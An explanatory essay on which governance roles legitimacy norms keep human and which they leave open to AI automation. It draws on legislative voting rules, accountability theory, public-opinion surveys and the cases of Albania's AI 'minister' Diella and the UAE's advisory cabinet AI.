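# Which governance roles legitimacy norms protect from automation, and which they leave exposed

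## Deciders, advisers and the requirement that a human answer for the decision

Legitimacy norms are shared expectations, written into law or not, about what makes a public decision rightful. Most people will pay a tax they dislike if an elected parliament voted for it, and most would object to a better tax that a clerk had secretly added to the law. One of the oldest of these norms is that an identifiable human must make the decision and answer for it afterwards. For most of history nobody needed to state this, because only humans could vote, sign or give an order. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write a bill, summarise the evidence for it and recommend how to vote on it, so it matters which parts of government the norm covers.

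A decider is a person whose vote, order or signature makes a public decision valid, such as a legislator, a minister or an official who signs a treaty. An adviser supplies a decider with analysis, drafts or arguments, but the adviser's own act does not make the decision valid. Advisers include the minister's economist, the legislator's assistant and the paid lobbyist, any of whom may shape a decision more than the person who signs it. An authorship requirement is a rule or norm that an identifiable human must take a given public act and answer for it. A role is protected if its defining act falls under such a requirement, and exposed if its output may lawfully and acceptably come from an AI system.

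This section tests the thesis that legitimacy norms protect deciders from automation and leave advisers exposed. If it holds, many people who go into governance hoping to make AI safer would be exposed, because they go in as researchers, staffers and advocates.

### One bill, from idea to statute

Suppose a member of the U.S. House of Representatives, Ms Hale, wants every public school to test its drinking water for lead. An assistant first writes a research note on how many schools still have lead pipes, what a test costs and which states already require testing. No rule requires a person to write it. Hale could get the same facts from a think tank or an AI system, and her colleagues would care only whether the figures were right.

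Then someone has to turn the idea into legal language. Members often use the House's own drafting lawyers, but they don't have to, and they may introduce text written by a trade association or a chatbot. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon 2025), a review of research on AI and political representation, lists drafting among the uses of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the same passage it mentions "micro legislation", meaning small, targeted changes of wording that alter how a law works. Only a Member can introduce the bill, so it has a human sponsor from that day, but nobody asks her who wrote each clause.

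Once the bill is public, a utilities association lobbies with a memo and a ready-made amendment, and a parents' group sends four hundred emails. Federal law requires paid lobbyists to register and disclose their clients, but it doesn't restrict what they use to write the memo. If a norm favours humans here, it applies to the meeting. *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum ("TAI" is transformative AI, which outperforms people at all work), groups Washington lobbyists with nannies and sports coaches, whose work depends on being there in person.

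The night before the vote, an aide hands Hale a two-page briefing with a recommendation. Her voters would expect her to understand what she is voting on. That expectation is about Hale, so a good briefing from a machine would meet it as well as a good one from the aide.

Rules on legislative voting tie each vote to a particular person. Rule III of the U.S. House of Representatives forbids a Member to authorise anyone else to cast her vote, and forbids anyone else to cast it. State chambers have their own rules, some with exceptions. Under the Louisiana House of Representatives' *Rule 10.3. Voting for members; prohibition; locking voting machines*, an outsider who votes for a member loses access to the floor for the rest of the session, but a member who is present in the chamber may ask a colleague to cast a specific vote on a specific question. The Louisiana rule therefore protects the member's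 choice more than the physical act of voting.

If the Senate passes the same text, the bill goes to the President, who under the Constitution signs it or returns it with objections. If he does neither for ten days while Congress is sitting, the bill becomes law unsigned, but he still had the chance to stop it. Whether he must sign by his own hand is a separate dispute. The rules therefore require a human to vote and to sign, and, more loosely, to put her name to the bill as a Member. A machine could have produced everything Hale read along the way without affecting the law's validity.

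### Where the requirement comes from

The requirement that a human decide is firmest where it is written into law. Under the U.S. Constitution, a representative must be at least twenty-five, a citizen for seven years and an inhabitant of the state that elects her. The framers did not have software in mind, but software has no age or citizenship, so it cannot hold the seat. Appointment works similarly. A minister or judge takes office by name, usually with an oath, and the powers of the office go to that person. Such provisions are hard to change, and courts can enforce many of them. But they cover only what they state, so a Member who always voted as her software recommended would fully comply with House Rule III.

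Institutional convention fills in much of what statutes leave out. British ministers answer to Parliament for their departments more by convention than by statute. The Commons would not excuse a minister who explained that an official had written the bad paragraph. The same conventions keep advisers out of public view. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on the "public service bargain" described by the political scientists Hood and Lodge, in which officials accept narrow discretion in return for secure jobs and little personal blame. Under this bargain, the author of a memo is already anonymous and therefore easy to replace.

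Public expectation is the least formal source, but the other two depend on it, since a legislature can amend a rule that voters no longer care about. Some of this expectation rests on an ethical view. The philosopher Christine Susienka argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even when the system consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts, because people in certain roles, such as judges, doctors and citizens, owe a human decision to those it affects. Not everyone will agree, and survey experiments have begun to measure how much people object to AI making such decisions. Her argument concerns who decides, so it doesn't offer comparable protection to a judge's research clerk.

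### Why a machine cannot answer for a decision

Accountability means that someone has to explain a decision and can be penalized for it. Schmitz and Bryson base their theory of AI in public administration on the penalty. The public can accept the power of civil servants, who carry out the laws that legislatures pass, because each of them answers to someone, in a chain that ends with an elected official whom voters can remove. In this theory, an official is legitimate to the extent that one can trace such a chain. The chain holds only if every link responds to reward and punishment. People do, because they value their time, rank, income and liberty. An AI system can respond to incentives too, but its operator can switch off the response, wipe the memory or alter the system almost at once, so nobody can count on a penalty to restrain it.

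The philosophers Floridi and Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial agents could be accountable without being responsible, and could be sanctioned by modification, disconnection or deletion. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this is ordinary security maintenance, and that nobody attributes responsibility to a fly by swatting it. The reply seems right for public decisions. Deleting a faulty system may prevent further errors, but a citizen it has already harmed still has nobody to question.

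When an organisation treats an AI system as the one that decided, responsibility is lost in what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink. A person can also be blamed for a system she had no means of steering, which they call a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from Elish. They attribute both problems to design and set three conditions for avoiding them. Lines of accountability must stay human, clear and just for any decision that AI affects. Users must be able to verify that a system's output is correct and appropriate. AI should be introduced only where it inhibits neither legitimacy nor stewardship, their word for the civil service's long-run work of keeping the state stable. Like procedure or hierarchy, a system that meets these conditions adds to what people in the institution can do but has no part in choosing the institution's goals.

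This gives a reason for treating deciders and advisers differently. A machine may write Hale's research note as long as a person can check it and a person answers for what follows. But the stewardship condition is harder for automated advice to meet than it first appears. Schmitz and Bryson follow the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who holds that bureaucracies stay steady because officials differ in moral outlook and correct one another; some question an instruction, and a few blow the whistle. Widespread AI could reduce that variety and leave the service less able to resist an extreme government. A ministry could automate its advisers one at a time without breaking any authorship requirement, and end up with nobody inclined to object.

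Verification is also harder than Schmitz and Bryson allow. They hold that officials can always judge a system by its inputs and outputs without knowing how it works, as long as both are legible to humans. Their example is a tool that highlights disputed points between two documents. A reader can check a highlighted point against the page, but finding an omission from a research note takes much of the work that the note was supposed to save.

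### "Cannot" and "may not"

Claims that AI cannot do a particular job have often proved wrong. In the early 2000s economists held that machines could take over routine tasks, whose rules a worker can spell out, but would struggle with tasks that rely on tacit judgment, such as medical diagnosis. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind describes how that distinction failed and asks what would be left for people if machines did everything better. Part of his answer is taste, since people may prefer that a human do certain things. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet a quarter of a century later human chess was more popular than it had been since 1972. He also points to tasks that people believe a human ought to perform, whatever the result, which he calls the moral limits of automation.

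A rule that machines "may not" do something can outlast any improvement in the technology, unlike a limit set by their current abilities. Susskind is still cautious, because tastes change and a moral limit holds firm only if it does not depend on results. Someone who wants a human judge because human judges decide better will lose that reason once a machine decides better. Someone who thinks only a fellow human should sit in judgment will keep theirs, though Susskind expects very good machines to test even this conviction. Schmitz and Bryson's argument about penalties falls between the two kinds of protection, because it concerns something a machine cannot do and would not become able to do through greater competence.

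Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to separate the two kinds of resistance by asking 2,357 U.S. adults about a sample drawn from 940 occupations, first with AI as it stood and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the share of occupations that respondents supported automating rose from 30% to 58%. A small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits in both cases. The result shows how much present resistance rests on doubts about performance, but it is weaker evidence of what people will refuse once such AI exists, because respondents were judging whole occupations and imagined AI.

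Legislators are better protected from automation than therapists in one respect, because a vote cast by a machine would not count, while patients are free to choose an AI therapist. Legislators can change their own rules, but *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* forecasts that resistance to automating legislators, judges and officials will weaken slowly, and that society will keep many of these roles human permanently.

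Automation exposure concerns only the "cannot" side. It estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do, usually by splitting the occupation into tasks and judging each one. If Hale's assistant has ten tasks of equal weight and AI could do eight, his exposure is 80%. The office might keep him for the other two, give him work that nobody had time for, or have one assistant cover what three did before, and his score would be the same in each case. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant response to generative AI in the job postings and layoffs of more exposed U.S. occupations, although the average worker put the chance of losing a job to it within two years at 20%. A null result this early tells us little about later years, but it does show that an occupation can be highly exposed without losing jobs. Hale herself might score nearly as high as her assistant,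 since she spends her days reading, writing, giving prepared speeches and answering letters. She could hand over all of that work and still have a job, because she would still hold the vote.

### Advisers who certify and deciders who only approve

The thesis divides the people around Hale's bill too cleanly, because some advisers are also institutional checkers, staff whose review an institution relies on before a text goes to decision. The House relies on its drafting lawyers to catch a text that does not do what its sponsor intends, and a ministry may rely on an official to confirm that somebody read the public's comments. These checkers are advisers by definition, since their acts do not make a law valid. Yet an office that replaced them with a machine could lose the human verification that Schmitz and Bryson require. Whether these jobs are protected from automation will depend on whether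 institutions regard the review as something a human must do, or only as something humans have always done.

Some deciders do little more than rubber-stamp recommendations, approving them without independent judgment. Rymon, drawing on the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, traces this to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and notes that people who only supervise a system gradually lose the skill to supervise it. Rymon's review also distinguishes the human who takes responsibility for a decision from the human who explains it, and warns that the explanation may be an after-the-fact rationalisation if the person never understood how the system reached its result. In FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, Arthur Sidney, a former chief of staff to a member of Congress, argues that a reviewer can satisfy a rule requiring a human in the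 process while lacking the time, information or institutional backing to challenge the system.

Legislatures did something similar long before AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Voting and Quorum Procedures in the House of Representatives* describes voice votes, in which those present call out "aye" or "no" together, as very common. Few Members may be on the floor, and no public record shows how each voted. Any Member can demand a recorded vote before the chair announces the result, but often none does. Hale's bill could pass that way without breaching Rule III, and her voters could not look up who had supported it.

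## Survey experiments: AI that decides compared with AI that advises

Ms Hale's constituents might object if a machine wrote her briefing, even though no rule forbids it. Researchers study such objections with survey experiments. They randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a scenario, for instance one in which politicians decide and one in which an AI system does, and compare the ratings. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a difference in the ratings to the difference between the versions.

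### A budget and a wind farm

In April 2019 Starke and Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to judge how the European Union (EU) sets its annual budget. Each person read a description of about 250 words and saw the same pie chart of spending. In one version EU politicians decided alone, in another an algorithm decided alone, and in a third the algorithm proposed a budget that the politicians then passed. Respondents rated the process from 1 to 5 on four counts: whether people like them could influence it, whether it was fair and appropriate, whether it would reach the EU's goals, and whether they accepted the decision.

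The algorithm deciding alone scored below the politicians on all four measures, although the budget was identical and respondents read that the algorithm used all available data to get the best result. When politicians passed the algorithm's proposal, only the score for citizens' influence fell, by about half as much as when the algorithm decided alone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that respondents consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. That is a strong conclusion to draw from gaps of half a point or less. The politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 for citizens' influence, so respondents thought poorly of their process too. The respondents were volunteers and better educated than Germans in general.

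Politicians needed to do little to make the process acceptable. Respondents rated the shared process almost as automated as the algorithm alone (4.16 against 4.52 out of 5), yet they thought it as fair as a decision by politicians. Starke and Lünich suggest that people value the politicians' power to change or overrule the proposal. But respondents read only that politicians passed it, so they could not tell whether the politicians had reviewed it carefully or rubber-stamped it.

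*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) used much the same design for a more local decision, where to put wind turbines. The researchers surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education. Regional officials approved the sites in both versions, but either an AI system or a citizens' council had proposed them. Respondents rated citizens' influence 0.23 points lower in the AI version, and the researchers detected no difference on the other measures. To test whether a sense of threat made people readier to accept AI, they also showed some respondents a minister's warning that energy had become a weapon, but it had no detectable effect.

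The table shows how far each arrangement fell below the version without AI.

| Rating (1 to 5) | EU budget: algorithm decides alone | EU budget: algorithm proposes, politicians pass | Wind turbines: AI proposes, officials approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.23 lower |
| Fairness of the process | 0.35 lower | no significant difference | no significant difference |
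| Reaching the goals | 0.22 lower | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Acceptance of the decision | 0.35 lower | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The wind experiment is the closer test of the thesis that advisers are exposed to automation, because a machine replaced human advisers while the deciders stayed the same. But those advisers were a council of citizens, and because such a council exists to give the public a say, removing it would lower the score for influence whatever replaced it. Lünich and colleagues similarly note that their two versions differ in how citizens take part as well as in the use of AI. A ministry's policy unit gives the public little say, so replacing it might reduce legitimacy even less, but they did not test that.

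### How much AI people want in the advice

Someone can rate two processes as equally fair and still prefer that AI had no part in either. Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) asked about that preference more directly in three studies of UK respondents' views on AI in public-sector decisions. Respondents wanted AI to carry considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and to advise rather than decide by itself. They accepted it more readily where a decision was less ideologically charged. This pattern suggests that a ministry could automate its cost estimates for new water pipes with less protest than its advice on religious schools.

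The public prefers to give experts more weight than AI. Experts are usually advisers, so this preference counts against the thesis. But no authorship requirement supports the preference, and a minister could ignore it without breaking any rule.

In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025, *Democracy by algorithm?*) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliaments. Respondents rated their support, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5, for AI helping parliamentarians take better decisions and for AI or robots taking decisions for politicians. UK respondents gave AI help an average of 2.12 and AI decisions 1.40. In Japan the averages were 2.48 and 2.21.

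Respondents preferred AI that helps MPs to AI that replaces their judgement, as the thesis predicts, and the gap was wide in the UK. Yet even AI help scored below the midpoint of 3 in both countries, and almost half the UK respondents did not support it at all. UK graduates were more favourable than others to AI that helps MPs and less favourable to AI that replaces MPs' judgement. The survey had no randomised comparison and no option in which MPs worked without AI.

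Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, did offer that option. They surveyed representative samples of the Swiss population before and after the launch of ChatGPT, with 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven kinds of decision, including granting a loan, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner. None was political, and only the prisoner's release was clearly a decision for the state.

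Averaged over the seven decisions, a human decision with AI advice was the most popular choice both times, at 42% and then 41%. Support for an AI decision with a human checking it fell from 30% to 26%, and support for AI alone fell from 8% to 7%. The share who wanted a human to decide without AI rose from 18% to 26%. For the weightiest decisions, including the prisoner's release, that share was about 40% in 2023. Most people therefore accept AI as an adviser, but a sizeable and growing minority do not.

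The comparison cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because the two surveys sampled different people and other news in the seventeen months between them may have affected opinions. It does count against the common assumption that people become more favorable to AI as it spreads, since almost half the respondents in the second survey had tried ChatGPT.

### The polls in which people would replace their legislators

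Some polls seem to contradict these findings. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reported that 51% of Europeans, but only 31% of Britons, supported giving parliamentary seats to algorithms. The university surveyed 2,769 people in eleven countries, an average of about 250 in each. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) put opposition to the idea at 69% in the UK, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany.

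The question's wording explains much of the result. In *Will AI replace policymakers?*, Pérez-Ortiz paraphrases it as asking respondents to consider reducing the number of MPs and giving those seats to an algorithm that would have access to their data "to maximise your interests". Respondents who only wanted a smaller parliament had to accept the algorithm too. The wording also assumed that the system would work and would serve the respondent's interests, which most voters would not assume of an MP. The algorithm would get only some of the seats, so the remaining human MPs might still outvote it. By contrast, Pickering and colleagues asked about "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" without mentioning any benefit, and the word "robots" may have put some respondents off.

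Support varies widely between polls. *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported half as much support two years earlier, when IE University asked about AI making important decisions about the running of the country. Lünich and colleagues cite a representative German survey in which about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions, while IE University's figure for German opposition implies that at most 46% were in favour. These surveys also differ in date and sample, so wording may not explain the whole gap. A clean test would put each question to a random half of one sample.

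Oscar Jonsson, academic director of the IE University centre that ran the 2021 survey, attributed its result to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). His colleague Diego Rubio had linked the 2019 result to growing mistrust of governments and politicians, TechCentral reported.

Pickering and colleagues found that in both the UK and Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more favourable to AI that helps parliamentarians. In Japan they were also more favourable to AI that takes the decisions, while in the UK trust made no significant difference to support for it. These results don't fit the idea that distrust makes people want AI to replace politicians, since those who trust government least should then support it most. Pickering and colleagues also cite research by König in Germany,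 where people with populist views were more sceptical of AI in politics. Distrust could still explain the poll in a weaker sense, since a respondent who is fed up with MPs may support any proposal to have fewer of them. On this evidence, the 51% reflects people's opinion of parliaments more than a wish to be governed by software.

### Whether anyone asked about the staff

None of these researchers asked respondents how they would feel if a ministry dismissed its analysts, or if Hale let her assistant go. They usually described AI that "supports" or "advises" a politician, without saying whether the politician keeps any human staff. One respondent may picture the tool working alongside the existing staff, and another may picture it replacing them. Approval of AI advice is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the public would accept the loss of human advisers.

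A few studies address similar questions. In IE University's 2021 survey, a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a human civil servant for deciding their welfare payments or approving a work visa. But these are decisions, so the result doesn't show how people view AI advisers. The Harvard survey of occupations described earlier covered whole jobs, but across the economy and with no decision-maker above the machine.

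*How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens' Expectations* reports survey experiments with a Norwegian panel about officials who deal with the public in person. When respondents read that these officials used AI as a support, they tended to care less about the officials' technical expertise, and sometimes wanted officials more like themselves. If the same held for policy staff, AI would lead the public to care less about the expertise ministers employ them for.

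*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) provides the strongest hint that people might mind. The study gave UK respondents short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail assessments, run either by people or with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered respondents' sense of control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when descriptions instead stressed the risk that officials could not assess the system, that citizens could not contest its decisions, or that government would come to depend on it.

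Dependence is the risk that involves staffing. As Wuttke and colleagues describe it, a government that cuts its human capacity finds it hard to go back, even when the AI system performs badly or the public turns against it. Their respondents were reacting to this and the other risks, rather than to officials losing their jobs. Still, dependence gives the public its own reason to care about who works in a ministry's back offices, if someone points it out.

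### Imagined systems and used ones

Nearly all this evidence consists of opinions about systems that respondents had only read about. The fieldwork ran from 2019 to 2024, so even the latest answers predate the AI systems of 2026. In 2022, Baumann and colleagues told respondents to consider AI already in use and its obvious further development, but not machines that surpass human intelligence. That was sensible at the time, but it limits what we can learn from the answers about more capable systems.

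What people think of an automated system can also differ from whether they use it. In a Belgian experiment that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also covers, Kleizen and colleagues found that fuller explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. The experiment measured stated willingness, not actual use. Experience may also change opinions, as when an opponent of AI in welfare decisions is paid on time for a year or a supporter is wrongly refused.

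Experiments in which people use a system are still rare. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, reports one with 181 participants. The researchers built an AI interviewer that asked people about their experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display that showed those experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. Participants who used the display saw the decision as more legitimate and trusted it more, even though they all faced an outcome they had opposed. Because the AI collected and presented testimony but did not make the decision, the result strengthens the case only for AI that advises. The sample was also small and the tool was designed to build trust, so an ordinary briefing system might not have the same effect.

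In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), participants tried three ways of contributing to AI policy in random order. In one of them, AI agents represented the participants. They preferred agents that argued more assertively for them, and they changed their own views more when they discussed the policy directly than when agents discussed it for them. Their preferences varied with their experience of AI, which is another reason not to assume that the answers of people new to such systems will last.

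When the public knows that AI was involved, reactions to real cases, such as Albania's AI minister and AI-written laws, are a better guide than any of these experiments. But the public does not know about most advisory uses of AI. A constituent who tells a survey that MPs should do without AI help cannot act on that view unless she knows which MPs use it.

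## Ministers and their advisers: AI in the cabinets of Albania and the United Arab Emirates

Survey respondents judge AI in government from a one-paragraph description, but two governments have now given AI systems a place in a real cabinet. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister in September 2025. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) said it would make an AI system an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. If legitimacy norms protect decision-making roles from automation but not advisory ones, the Albanian plan should have run into legal trouble and the Emirati plan should not have. That is roughly what happened, although the trouble has had little effect on the Albanian government so far.

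### A minister missing from the decree

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians request public documents. The government developed it with Microsoft and gave it the face of a woman in traditional dress. On 11 September Rama presented a new cabinet that included Diella. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), he promised that tenders for government contracts would become "100% incorruptible". Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports his reasoning that a machine would leave officials less discretion, and so less room for nepotism.

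In law, Diella held no office. Two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama and one appointing his ministers, made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, but neither appointed Diella to anything. The Albanian Government's published list of the new cabinet included Rama and sixteen ministers who swore an oath with a hand on the Constitution. Diella appears only in Rama's entry, as a "virtual Ministry" under his responsibility. Yet Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reported that the government's website described Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

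On 18 September parliament met to vote on the new government's programme, and Rama gave Diella the floor. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) describes a three-minute address from two large screens. The speech included the claim that the Constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", only of duties such as accountability and transparency. Opposition deputies banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in a chamber of 140. Because the vote was for a whole government, it does not show how many deputies would have accepted a machine as a minister.

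The speech conceded that Diella had no citizenship and added that it had "no personal ambition or interests either". The writer evidently meant this as a guarantee against corruption. By Schmitz and Bryson's reasoning about penalties, Diella's lack of interests is the main objection to having it as a minister, because it has nothing to lose. Special prosecutors have since charged Rama's human deputy, Belinda Balluku, with interfering in tenders for infrastructure projects. She denies the charge but has to answer it.

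### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the President had exceeded his powers, since only parliament could create a new ministerial structure (NOA, *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare*, 2025). They also argued that Diella did not meet the requirements for a minister. DW had pointed to Article 100 of the Constitution, which requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, meaning a human being.

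The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), an account of the judgment, the court declined to examine the merits. The procedure that the deputies had used is for reviewing general rules, and the passages applied to one person, Rama. The deputies also could not bring a dispute over powers between institutions, because they had not shown that anyone had taken one of their powers. The court found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet. Diella was a platform without legal personality, so the qualifications for ministers did not apply to it.

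Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented, holding that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also held that presenting Diella as a minister went beyond political image-making and conflicted with the law on how the cabinet and the administration are organised. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the majority did not confirm the appointment as constitutional.

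The majority nevertheless set limits on AI in public office. Using a technological tool cannot create, widen, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and the official remains responsible for what he does with it. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that institutions must keep such systems under human oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. One judge agreed with the outcome but objected that the majority had addressed questions the deputies had not raised.

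All the judges whose views these reports describe agree that a machine cannot hold a minister's powers, but they disagree about the title. Because the majority regards Diella as a tool, the rules for ministers do not apply to it, and Rama may go on calling it a minister. The powers matter more than the title in determining which work stays with people. But the title could still mislead a company that loses a contract and does not know whom to hold responsible, which is how an ethics sink begins.

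The ruling gives a minister's staff less protection. An official must answer for a procurement decision and somebody must oversee the system, but none of these reports mentions a rule requiring a person to compare the bids or check the paperwork. Under the court's limits, a ministry could probably automate most of that work as long as a named official approved the result.

### Whether Diella has decided a tender

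There is no public evidence that Diella had decided any tender by November 2026, and Rama's own timetable makes it unlikely that it had. A month after the announcement, DW found that Diella was a chatbot answering simple questions on e-Albania, with no sign of a decision-making role. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that this had not changed. The following month, Rama set 2027 as the date for completing the procurement reform, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026).

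By late May, Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and the World Bank had cleared them. Rama said the government was now ready to start building an electronic procurement system with AI, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. Nobody had yet built that system, so Diella could hardly have been awarding contracts through it. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces a later video message from the avatar. Its script lists more than three million interactions with the public and help in issuing over 160,000 sealed documents, but no contracts. It mentions procurement as a task to which Diella will contribute.

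Rama says that ministers no longer have anything to do with tenders because a central purchasing body now runs the ones that ministries used to run. If he is right, the reform moved this power from ministers to other officials.

In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying the process would be "manually auditable", so that losing companies could check every page. This is a sensible safeguard because losing bidders have money at stake, which gives them a stronger reason than most officials to read the file. It works less well when a tender's conditions unfairly favoured one company from the start, since every page could still be in order.

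### The people behind the avatar

Anila Bisha, a stage and screen actor, recognised her face and voice when Rama presented his cabinet on television. Shehu reports that she had signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for the e-Albania assistant, and that nobody told her about the minister. In February 2026 she was suing the Council of Ministers, the state's information technology agency AKSHI, the company involved in producing the avatar, and Rama himself. She wants €1 million in damages and an end to the use of her image. The government calls the claim baseless.

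On 23 February the administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend the avatar. According to NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026), the judge also refused damages. Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* describes only the refusal of a temporary order that would have lasted until the court settled the main case, which better fits the kind of request Bisha had made.

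Bisha told reporters that people who dislike the prime minister now hate her too. She is close to a literal "moral crumple zone", since she takes the blame for an avatar she does not control. Strangers address her as "Minister Diella", and she says she feared what the avatar would say in parliament. Nobody can sue Diella, so Bisha sued the institutions and the man behind it, which shows where legal responsibility lies.

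AKSHI, which oversees Diella, is under criminal investigation. In December 2025 a special court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials of the agency. According to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, prosecutors accuse the agency's director and her deputy of breaking procurement rules and working with a criminal organisation that won contracts. They also suspect the group of organising the abduction of a technology entrepreneur whose company had complained about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. No court has convicted anyone, and the contract for Diella is not among the suspect tenders.

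The case matters even if Diella itself was not compromised. Erjon Curraj, an expert in digital transformation whom the journalists interviewed, points out that an AI system depends on the people who build it, supply its data, maintain it and verify its results. If the new procurement system works as Rama intends, some of those people could influence who wins contracts more than most ministers do, though they would take no ministerial oath and few voters would know their names. Automating an official's judgment can move influence to advisers whom the public knows even less about.

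### An adviser to the Emirati cabinet

In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would hold the same position on the boards of federal bodies and government companies. He said it would analyse decisions as the members took them and provide technical advice. An advisory member has no vote, so the plan did not change the human members' authority.

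Little is public about how the system has been used since then. On 22 January 2026, the month in which it was due to take its place, the secretary-general of the cabinet, Maryam Al Hammadi, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI may inform decisions, "but responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". She was talking about AI in regulation, in particular a system that the government is developing to help produce legislation, and the cabinet's account does not mention the advisory member. She also said that legislators and lawyers would need training for jobs that combine law with data and technology, so she expects to keep human advisers, though in different work.

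The system's influence depends on details that the announcement left open, such as whether ministers must consult it before every decision or only if they wish, whether the minutes record its advice, and whether a minister who rejects the advice must explain why. If consultation, recording and explanation were all required, a minister could find it safer to follow the system's advice than to reject it, even though the system has no vote.

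The UAE is a test of how far the requirement for a human decider depends on democracy. The hereditary rulers of seven emirates govern the country, and voters do not choose the cabinet. It therefore lacks the chain of accountability to voters that Schmitz and Bryson describe, yet its government also kept the decision with people.

Legitimacy norms may have little to do with this. Rulers who don't face elections have a reason to keep power anyway, and a speech in Davos is partly for foreign investors and governments. Still, an adviser's job is no safer if the decider's motive is self-interest, because a ruler who would never give up his own authority may be willing to replace the people who brief him.

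### A prime minister's second opinion

Most ministers who consult AI do so without formally adding it to the cabinet. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used chatbots, including ChatGPT, for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done, or whether the government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Others worried about what he might be revealing to the companies that run the chatbots, and his spokesman said he did not enter sensitive information.

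Dignum's objection is about who decides, and Kristersson had a good defence against it. Swedish law did not stop him from asking anyone for advice, and he remained answerable for how he used it. The criticism is stronger if it is about how much he relied on the chatbot, which outsiders could not see.

On 30 November 2026 the Swedish parliament approved Kristersson for another term, although his bloc had narrowly lost the September election. ETV Bharat's *Sweden's Parliament Hands Kristersson For New Term* (2026) reports 127 votes in favour, 158 against and 63 abstentions. A Swedish candidate is approved unless a majority of the 349 members vote against him. The Centre Party had rejected the Left Party's demands and joined his coalition. The vote therefore resulted from a bargain between parties and is not evidence of whether Swedes minded the chatbots.

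The phrase "second opinion" comes from medicine, where another doctor examines the same complaint independently. A chatbot has only the prime minister's description of the problem and what it learned in training. Researchers can test whether its answer is independent of the person asking.

### How advice shapes a decision that a human signs

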